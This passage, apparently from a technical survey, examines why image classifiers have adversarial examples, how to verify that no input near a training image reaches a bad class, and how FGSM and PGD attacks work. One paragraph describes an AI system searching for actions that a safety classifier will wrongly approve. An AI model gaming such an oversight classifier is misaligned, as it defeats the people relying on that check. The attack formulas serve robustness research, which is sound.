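where f is the network under attack, t is the wrong class, y is the true class and F is the average output of several other networks. The perturbation has to fool f while the other networks go on giving the right answer. When Crawford and colleagues relabelled images perturbed in this way and trained new networks on them, clean accuracy was 11.3% for random classes and 7.8% for the next class, about what guessing would achieve. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say that their own findings leave room for other causes.

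Nakkiran's search is designed to avoid shared patterns, so we can't infer from its success how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more copies of each network from different initial weights. For every successful attack on the original network, they measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the copies' output hardly changed, and a score of 1 means that it changed as much as it typically would if an image of a frog were replaced with one of a horse. The next table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.1.

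| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: attacks scoring below 0.1 | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

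At the smallest perturbation limit, most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited something that its copies lacked, but almost none did at the usual limit of 8/255.

The network-specific failures still exist at 8/255, because the larger ball contains every failure within 1/255 of an image. But PGD keeps lowering the loss for its target class after it crosses the boundary, and with more room it reaches images that all the networks misclassify. Failures very close to an image therefore seem more likely to be specific to one network, and so harder to find by attacking a substitute.

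Crawford and colleagues report further results suggesting that ordinary adversarial examples and those made by Nakkiran's method exploit different weaknesses, rather than the same weakness to different degrees. They applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to images already perturbed by up to 16/255. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for examples made by Nakkiran's method. Of the latter, 85.7% went back to the true label.

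The other result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 at the 1/255 limit from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 (about 3/255). Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051 (13/255). Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore reduced one kind of failure without affecting the other, which is good evidence that they have different causes.

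Crawford and colleagues point out that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Their score also depends on the copies having similar decision boundaries, which may not be true for other architectures or when training varies a lot from run to run.

### Features that share dimensions

A network could also misclassify an image because of how it stores features. Suppose a layer with n units represents each feature by a direction in its n-dimensional space. If it stores more than n features, which researchers call superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This works well when only a few features are active at a time, because the interference is small and the network can remove it by subtracting a constant. But an attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up in one target feature.

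If 100 features have directions of length 1 spread evenly through 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between any one direction and the other 99 add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. An attacker who changes the other 99 features by a total ℓ2 length of δ, in proportion to their overlaps with the target feature, shifts the target's reading by 2δ. A random change of the same length to those 99 features shifts it by about 0.2δ. If all the directions were at right angles, neither change would affect it.

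Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied this in a small model of the same size, which compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. They could not set the amount of superposition directly, but it increases in such models when each feature is active less often, so they trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active from 100% down to 10% of the time. They attacked each model with perturbations 10% as long as an average input and compared the damage with that done to the model with no superposition.

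Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models stored features in opposite pairs. When the attack targeted one output feature at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and superposition was about 0.99. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in models trained on equally sparse data. In the one pair of models that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, features interfered twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But the robust models resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

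These models reconstruct their inputs rather than classify images. Evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can list the features a real network stores. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active items in a large dictionary. They reasoned that more superposition should make this harder. They compared four ImageNet ResNet18 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks.

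They say they know of no other explanation for this, but non-robust features are another possible explanation. If adversarial training makes a network stop using faint patterns, the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. Superposition would then fall as a side effect of the change that made the network robust, even though it hadn't caused the fragility.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary items were active for clean and perturbed images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect the large increase if PGD works through interference, but it may also occur because the autoencoders describe unfamiliar activity inefficiently. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not determine how much of the fragility superposition causes, because they had no way to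 change it in a real network without changing anything else.

### Regions of confident classification

Salvatore and colleagues start from a network's classes rather than its features. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as every possible image that the network assigns to c with confidence above 0.9:

$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

One view is that the set of inputs a network assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the set of natural images of that class, and therefore takes up so much of the input space that every photograph is close to it. A picture of a truck would therefore have an adversarial example for the class "cat" nearby.

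To sample the region, they start from uniform random noise and repeatedly step in the direction that most increases log p(c|x), clipping pixel values to [0, 1]. They stop when the confidence passes 0.9. After collecting a million samples per class, they estimate the dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal axes:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

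If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from a sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, r₂/r₁ exceeds a value u with probability u⁻ᵈ. For d = 20, the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first about 15% of the time, and for d = 500 this almost never happens.

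| Data and network | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | – |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |

The ImageNet samples used a threshold of 0.8. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, the estimated dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to lower it. The distance from the starting noise to the region also grew as the dimension fell. Samples from most networks look like static, but a few from the most robust networks are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The recognisable samples came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios.

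To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point of the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from another random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term is the part of the distance perpendicular to the ellipsoid, which shrinks as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. The second is the part that remains if the point lies beyond its edge. With semi-axes between 6 and 30, they report a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids on CIFAR-10 and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Two random points are typically at a squared distance of 512. (The formula itself gives only about 11 for the full-dimensional case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.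 A direct calculation with the unequal axes gives about 52.)

The model shows that a region with more dimensions can be closer to a random point, but it does not reproduce how close real adversarial examples are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the length of the longest perturbation that the usual limits allow. In the model, a modest reduction in dimension also adds little distance once the dimension is already low. Reducing it from 250, about the level of today's most robust networks, to 10, the level of natural images, would increase the distance only from 21.7 to 22.6.

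### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise?

Every sample begins as uniform noise, which varies equally in all directions. A million samples of pure noise in 3,072 dimensions would have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{3072}{1+3072/10^6}\approx3063,$$

where the small correction reflects the finite number of samples. Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 for the ordinary network. For ImageNet the same calculation gives about 130,800, and they report over 130,000. The samples from ordinary networks are therefore almost indistinguishable, by this measure, from the noise they started as.

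Other details in the paper fit this reading. The distance from the starting noise to the region falls towards zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional regions, so the search hardly moved. The variances of an ordinary network's samples cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12, or 0.083, that uniform noise has in every direction. Salvatore and colleagues describe the samples' frequency spectrum as effectively white noise and take it as a property of the region. But the search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so the spectrum could equally be a property of the starting points.

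A low participation ratio can also reflect how far the search moved. Suppose the search keeps all the starting noise and adds movement, with the same total variance as the noise, along ten directions that all the samples share. The ratio drops from 3,072 to about 40, although the samples still vary in all 3,072 directions. A robust network responds weakly to small changes, so the search has to move farther, and shared patterns can then account for more of the variance. The correlation between low dimension and large distance, which Salvatore and colleagues present as a confirmed prediction, therefore results partly from how dimension is measured.

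The word "dimension" poses a more basic problem. If a network with continuous outputs is 95% confident about an image, it is also more than 90% confident about every image in some small ball around it. The region where its confidence exceeds 90% therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. Even a perfectly robust classifier must accept a full-dimensional ball around each photograph, just as people recognise a cat through a little static in any direction. Natural photographs, by contrast, are a sample of what cameras produce, not of everything people would call a cat. The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, so even a set of isolated points, whose dimension is zero, can have a ratio close to 3,072.

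The ten regions also cannot each fill most of the input space. A classifier cannot give the same image a more than 90% chance of being a cat and a more than 90% chance of being a truck, so the regions do not overlap and on average occupy at most a tenth of the space. In high dimensions, though, a region can be close to nearly every point and still have a tiny volume, like the error sets on the spheres. The class regions of ordinary networks may well be close to nearly every point, which is a weaker claim than that they fill the space.

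In the paper's appendices, Salvatore and colleagues address part of the objection by repeating the search from natural images of other classes and measuring the distance to the "truck" region. For each network, this distance was slightly shorter than the distance from noise, and the two were strongly correlated. So the closeness of the region is not an artefact of starting from noise. But they report only distances for this search, not dimensions, so it doesn't show that samples started from natural images would also have a participation ratio near 3,060.

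It also makes the explanation nearly circular. Saying that the cat region is near every photograph amounts to saying that nearly every photograph has a targeted adversarial example for "cat". The dimension was supposed to explain why, but the samples support that part of the argument least.

### Correlation across networks

Even if the dimension estimates were reliable, their correlation with robust accuracy would not show that one causes the other. Most robust networks have had adversarial training, which makes their outputs respond less to small changes in the input. That alone would raise robust accuracy and lengthen the search that starts from noise.

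Some of the difference between the networks could also come from their general level of confidence, because the threshold is fixed at 0.9. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often over 95% confident. The threshold therefore includes many real photographs for an ordinary network and excludes most of them for a robust one.

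Salvatore and colleagues also had to vary the sampling, adding noise or momentum to the search for some of the more robust networks. For two combinations of network and class, the search never reached the threshold. They left out networks whose gradients are known to mislead a search.

One of the paper's own networks is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, that robustness cannot improve without lower-dimensional regions. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, but the participation ratios used to estimate the dimensions of its class regions still range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Most of the gain in robustness up to that point came while the estimated dimensions remained in the thousands.

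Their experiment with CLIP, which matches images to captions, supports the same conclusion as the noise calculation. They counted an image as belonging to a caption if the similarity between the two embeddings was at least 0.6. Natural images score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Starting from noise again, they found a participation ratio above 135,000 and a two-neighbour estimate of at least 3,450 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", produced nearly the same figures.

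With the gibberish prompt, Salvatore and colleagues ruled out the complexity of real concepts as the reason for the high dimension. The prompt also shows that the measurement doesn't depend on what CLIP has learned about bedrooms, as one would expect if the figures came mainly from the starting noise and from how easily small changes move the embedding. The experiment does show, worryingly, that a search can find images that look like static but match either caption far better than a real photograph typically matches its own caption.

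### What would tell the explanations apart?

The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence that networks respond to faint patterns in the data. A horse region that is merely close to every frog would not explain why a second network can learn to recognise horses from the perturbations, or why the same perturbation can fool both networks. Superposition can explain both results if the interference activates features that help recognise real horses and independently trained networks arrange their features in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis found strikingly similar arrangements in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of their small models, but models with 20 hidden units are too small to support a claim about networks that classify photographs.

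Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, because their whole class regions shrink. This objection is much weaker if the measured shrinkage reflects longer searches, since a search also has to change an image more before a network that ignores faint patterns becomes confident.

Another test uses a training set built from a robust network's features, which is meant to exclude faint patterns. If those patterns were the only cause of adversarial examples, a network trained on this set in the ordinary way should be hard to fool. Crawford and colleagues trained such a network, and its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Network-specific failures, which the new data would not prevent, do not seem to explain the difference. Only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255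 scored below 0.1 on their measure, so most exploited patterns that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had again learned non-robust features, even from images designed to exclude them. Apparently, a feature that is robust in one network can be made up of parts that another network uses in a fragile way.

Testing the superposition and class-region explanations calls for experiments that change the supposed cause directly. Widening a network's layers gives its features more room, but a wider network may use that room to store more features. To test the class-region explanation, researchers could train a network without adversarial examples, penalise broad class regions, and measure whether robust accuracy rises.

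Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained small networks one layer at a time, setting a target ratio of distances between examples of different classes to distances between examples of the same class. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks kept more of their accuracy under attack than networks trained in the usual way, and their hidden-layer activity became concentrated in fewer directions from layer to layer. However, the method intervenes on the geometry of hidden layers rather than of regions in input space. The main results also come only from tests with random noise and a single gradient step, and a network can resist a single step while a longer search still finds errors nearby.

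## How would one check whether anything close to a training example reaches a bad class?

One can look for adversarial examples without knowing why they exist, which researchers still disagree about. Suppose a network classifies traffic lights for a self-driving car. If it mistakes a green light for yellow, the car stops unnecessarily, but if it mistakes a red light for green, the car may hit someone. Before using the network, its developers could go through every training photograph of a red light and check whether the network labels any similar image "green".

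### The check and its three answers

Let D be the training set, B the set of bad classes, and G(x) the region of inputs that count as similar to x. For every x in D whose true class is not in B, the check asks whether there is an input x′ such that

$$x'\in G(x)\cap[0,1]^m \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x')\in B,$$

where the cube [0, 1]ᵐ contains all valid images with m pixel values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use nearly the same form, with a region around each input and a set of target labels.

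A program can give one of three answers for each training example:

- **An example:** the program returns an input in G(x) that the network puts in B, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on it.
- **A proof of absence:** no input in G(x) reaches B.
- **No answer:** the search failed, or time ran out.

The complete verifier described in *Reluplex* (2017) reports these answers as SAT, UNSAT and TIMEOUT. PGD can never prove that no adversarial example exists. If it searches near each of 45,000 images and finds nothing, all of them remain undecided, and reporting them as safe would be a mistake.

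*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) checks whether the bad class can outscore the correct class anywhere in a region, which is easier to encode than checking whether it can outscore every other class. If it can't, the network never outputs the bad class in that region. If it can, the result may still be a false alarm, because a third class may score higher than both. For example, suppose green is the bad class and an image of a red light scores 2 for red, 3 for green and 5 for yellow. Green outscores red, but the network outputs yellow.

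A network that never classifies any image as green would also pass, so the developers have to measure separately how often it recognises real green lights.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. Testing for one bad class takes 45,000 checks, one for each image outside that class, and testing for every wrong class separately takes 450,000. Each step of PGD uses about as much compute as training on the image once, so running 100 steps around every image uses roughly as much as 100 epochs of ordinary training, which is feasible.

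Proofs can take far longer. Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, for a small MNIST network trained in a way that makes proofs easier. At that rate, the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about two and a half days. For a network with 300 hidden units, *Reluplex* took 6 seconds to prove that one input was safe at a radius of 0.01, but four hours at a radius of 0.1. At four hours each, 60,000 proofs would take about 27 years on one machine, although they can run in parallel.

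### From single inputs to regions

The 300-unit network comes from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The network takes five numbers describing another aircraft's position, heading and speed relative to the drone, and outputs one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". *Reluplex* defines a network as δ-locally robust at x if every input within ℓ∞ distance δ of x gets the same label as x. The paper tests this for five arbitrary inputs at five radii. For one input, the verifier found an input with a different label within a radius of 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025.

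Local robustness can't be extended to all inputs by requiring that any two inputs within δ of each other get the same label. As Gopinath and colleagues point out, any useful classifier has close pairs on opposite sides of a decision boundary. *Reluplex* instead defines a network as globally robust if its scores for any two inputs within δ differ by no more than a set amount. To verify this, a program has to analyze two copies of the network at once, over the whole input space. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Reluplex could handle networks of several hundred units for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness. Checking every training example falls between the two, since it involves many local checks but doesn't cover the rest of the input space.

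*Reluplex* also checks for a bad class without using training examples. The verifier proved two properties, each for 42 networks, which state that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Engineers could define the region of inputs to check because each input number has a physical meaning. A check on images has to use the training examples instead, because nobody can define the region of all images that show a red light.

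Gopinath and colleagues built regions from groups of training examples. They grouped the examples with k-means, which divides points into k clusters around their averages, and set k to the number of classes. They then kept splitting any cluster that contained more than one class until every cluster contained only one. Each region is a ball around a cluster's centre. Its radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre, because inputs farther out are more likely to belong to another class.

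They then asked about one wrong class at a time, which they call targeted robustness. Of 7,100 clusters of ACAS Xu inputs, they tested the 40 densest and gave the verifier 12 hours for each:

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof for every wrong class | 18 |
| Proof for some wrong classes, no answer for the others | 9 |
| No answer for any class | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

The paper gives no result for the other four. In four of the six clusters with counterexamples, the verifier still found failures after the search was limited to realistic headings and speeds. The system's developers agreed that these were real errors but considered them unimportant border cases. On MNIST, the verifier found counterexamples in all ten clusters tested.

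The 18 proofs cover less than they seem to. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with the ℓ2 norm, but Reluplex cannot handle ℓ2 balls, so they verified ℓ1 balls of the same radius, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. In five dimensions, such a ball fills about 5% of the volume of the corresponding ℓ2 ball. Using the average distance as the radius also leaves out many of the cluster's own training examples, those farthest from the centre, where Gopinath and colleagues expect the network to be least accurate. Verifying a separate ball around every training example would include them all but require many more proofs.

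AI alignment researchers are interested in similar guarantees for classifiers that judge whether an AI system's proposed action is acceptable. The bad class is then "acceptable", and the check would start from actions known to be catastrophic. A classifier that is right about practically every ordinary action is still dangerous if the system searches for actions that the classifier will approve. But such a search can go beyond the neighbourhood of the training examples. It is also much harder to say when two actions are similar enough to deserve the same verdict than when two images are.

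### What counts as similar?

Most work takes G(x) to be an ε-ball. An ℓ∞ ball is especially convenient for verifiers because linear inequalities describe it exactly, but the ball leaves out harmless changes such as one-pixel shifts. A failure in the ball shows that the network is fragile near x, though the failing image may be one that no camera would produce. Such a failure matters a great deal if an attacker can edit the pixels, but otherwise it is only indirect evidence about how the network will behave in use.

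One can instead search the region that Stutz and colleagues used, the images that a generative model's decoder produces from latent vectors near that of x. This excludes images with faint added noise and any realistic image that the decoder cannot produce. If the decoder is accurate, a failure is a realistic image that the network misclassifies, which is more worrying for ordinary use. But an inaccurate decoder may produce an image that really belongs to the bad class. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that finding no failures in one kind of region is poor evidence that the other has none.

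The developers could also list transformations that should not change the label, such as rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to three pixels. Failures are then easy to interpret, as when the network classifies a red light as green after the image is rotated by 8°. Whole-pixel shifts are few enough to test one by one, but rotation angles are continuous, so testing a grid of angles proves nothing about the angles in between. The list also misses any change the developers didn't think of. The transformations need limits because large ones can change the correct label, as when turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

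*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a perfect measure of distance, which would make this choice unnecessary, is as hard as classification itself. A perfect measure would always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. With such a measure, we could classify any image correctly by comparing it with one example from each class and choosing the class of the nearest.

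Ordinary norms are far from perfect in this sense. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, although a random change of the same length is too faint to see.

### How large should the region be?

If the radius is too small, the check covers almost nothing beyond the training example itself. For example, an ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1/255 contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

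If the radius is too large, the ball contains images that really belong to another class. Tramèr and colleagues write O(x) for the label that people would give x, and define the smallest change that alters it as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

where y is the original label and ⊥ means that people see no recognisable class. For a check with bad classes, the relevant distance is the one to the nearest image that people would put in B. Once the radius exceeds this distance, a perfect classifier fails the check. Worse, a proof that nothing in the ball reaches B is then also a proof that the classifier mislabels some real members of B.

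Tramèr and colleagues call an image an invariance-based adversarial example if a small change alters its true label but the network still predicts the old one. They made such images from MNIST test digits. For each test digit, they searched slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes for the closest match, then used it as a guide for altering the test digit within a set limit. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

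Forty people then classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The next table shows how often at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

| Change allowed | Made by | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Few pixels, any amount each | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

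In the second row, the successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

They ran the altered digits through a network with a proof of 87% robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of up to 0.4 alters the true label.

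This result depends mostly on the radius. A network that provably gives one label throughout a ball must misclassify every image in the ball with a different true label, regardless of its training. But Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained against changes of up to 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Training a network to ignore small changes can therefore make it ignore larger changes that alter the correct label.

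Distances between photographs in a dataset can overstate the safe radius, because the ball around a photograph can contain convincing pictures of another class that are not in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes would give a safe radius of about 27/255. Yet Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. The usual limit of 8/255 is about a third of that size.

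Class separation is also a poor guide for choosing the training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a radius less than a fifth of the one derived from class separation. For a simple two-dimensional dataset, the best radius was about twice the derived one.

A single radius for all examples is also a compromise. *Reluplex* recommends setting thresholds separately for different inputs, because some lie much closer to a legitimate boundary than others. For a bad-class check, people could look at altered versions of a sample of training images to find how much change it takes before they see the bad class. This takes human time, but it tests the assumption behind every norm-based guarantee.

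### Why a clean training set is weak evidence about new inputs

Suppose that, for each training example, a proof shows that no image within distance ε reaches a bad class. Let t be a new image at distance s from one of these examples. If s is less than ε, that example's proof also covers every image within ε − s of t, because all of those images are within ε of the example. If s is larger than ε, that example's proof does not cover t.

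New photographs nearly always lie outside the ball around a training image. Under ℓ∞, a difference of more than 8/255 in one pixel value is enough to put t outside. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that the ℓ∞ distance between two data examples is almost always very close to 1, the largest possible value. Yang and colleagues found no CIFAR-10 test image within 0.220 of a training image from another class, which is seven times the usual limit of 8/255. Training images of the same class could be somewhat closer, but we should still expect only near-copies to fall inside any ball that the check covers.

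Enlarging the balls until they reach new images does not solve this. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a "misalignment problem", in which an image is closer to an image of another class than to images of its own. A ball large enough to connect such an image with its own class may also contain images of other classes.

A network can resist attack close to its training images and still fail close to test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, a gap of about 50 points. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%. A search around the training images would therefore have found almost no adversarial examples, even though more than half of the test images had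 a misclassified point within the same distance. On MNIST the gap was small, with robust test accuracy around 90%.

Schmidt and colleagues use a simple model to study how much data robustness requires. In the same model, a classifier can pass the check near its training examples but fail it near new inputs. Inputs of one class are scattered around a point θ and inputs of the other around −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. A linear classifier has weights w equal to the average of the training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second class. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 3, let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and suppose there is only one training example, so that w is that example or its negative.

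For a new input, the score in favour of the true class is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 950, so errors are extremely rare. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5‖w‖₁, or about 12,600, so almost every new input has an adversarial example. But the training example scores about 100,000, because w contains the same noise as the example, so it passes the check by a wide margin.

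A robust classifier exists in this example, since using θ itself as the weights would limit the attacker's effect to 5,000. The learner can get close to that with more data, since averaging ten examples cancels enough noise to reduce the effect to about 5,700. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and small enough for one example to give good ordinary accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, and no learning algorithm can do much better.

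A classifier can pass the check on more training images while becoming less robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, continued adversarial training long after the usual stopping point. Robust loss on training images kept falling, but robust accuracy on test images peaked and then declined, an effect they call robust overfitting. The table gives test accuracy at the peak and at the end of training, both for ℓ∞ limits.

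| Images | ε | Robust, peak | Robust, end | Unperturbed, peak | Unperturbed, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The "unperturbed, peak" column gives results for the checkpoint that the paper's comparison reports as best, either for unperturbed images or for robustness. The ImageNet figures at the end of training varied a lot from epoch to epoch. On the first three datasets, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while robustness fell, so neither the training set nor an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the decline.

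Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network learns to resist only the weak single-step attack used to train it. A stronger search around the training examples exposes catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because in the latter the network does become more robust around those examples. Their most reliable remedy was to stop training early, which requires testing on a separate set of images to find when robustness has peaked.

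More recent networks have the same problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust error on CIFAR-10 training images fell while robustness on test images worsened. The effect was strong for larger perturbation limits and mild at 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the test images that lose robustness late in training. The network still classifies most of them correctly when they are unperturbed, but its accuracy on them drops steeply as the perturbations grow. The paper attributes this to noise that the network memorised from its training images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes low robust training error with high test error as a persistent challenge. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the difference between robust training and test accuracy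 as a standard measure of a method's quality.

However, the best RobustBench model that Bunzel lists has a robust test accuracy of 75.28%, so its gap can be at most about 25 points, half the 2018 gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* claims that a different training objective eliminates robust overfitting. This means only that test robustness no longer declines late in training, so a large gap could remain.

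### What the results are good for

Training examples are realistic inputs, so a network that must never give a bad class to inputs similar to realistic ones must also never give one to inputs close to its training examples. A single confirmed failure near a training example therefore shows that the network does not meet the requirement, even if the search that found it is unreliable.

Each failure also gives the developers a specific example, which someone has to examine before treating it as a fault. For one ACAS Xu network, Reluplex found an input whose advisory disagreed with the lookup table the network was meant to replace. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 networks, but the developers decided the behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict.

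The developers can also add the failures to the training data and repeat the process, which amounts to adversarial training focused on the bad class. After that, finding no failures near the same examples mostly shows that the training worked on those examples. To find out whether the network has improved more generally, the developers need to run the check around examples they didn't use in training.

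These examples do not always need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into two parts, which measure whether the predicted label is correct and whether it stays the same under perturbation. Only the first part requires the true label. They used unlabelled images to reduce the second part and got better robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the traffic-light network, developers could search around unlabelled street photographs for small changes that switch the network's output from another label to "green", though they would still have to confirm that the light was not actually green.

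If every held-out example can be either proved safe or shown to fail, the share that fail is an estimate of the failure rate for new inputs of the same kind. Tjeng and colleagues did this for an MNIST network at a limit of 0.1, finding an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and proving that none existed for the rest. With 10,000 test digits, the rate for new digits from the same source should be within about 0.4 percentage points of this figure. If all 10,000 had passed, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That may be low enough if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the starting image needs only one that fails.

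## How do gradient-based searches find misclassified neighbours?

The simplest gradient-based search is the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues took along the sign of the loss gradient. They called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

To aim for a chosen class t, the attacker steps downhill on the loss for t, which gives x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). The step is guaranteed to be the worst case only for a linear classifier, but it often fools deep networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 test images by about a fifth of the pixel values' standard deviation, and a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of them.

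The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss at the original input, then takes one step to a corner of the cube of allowed inputs around it. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can end at a correctly classified input even when the cube contains a misclassified one.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

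$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

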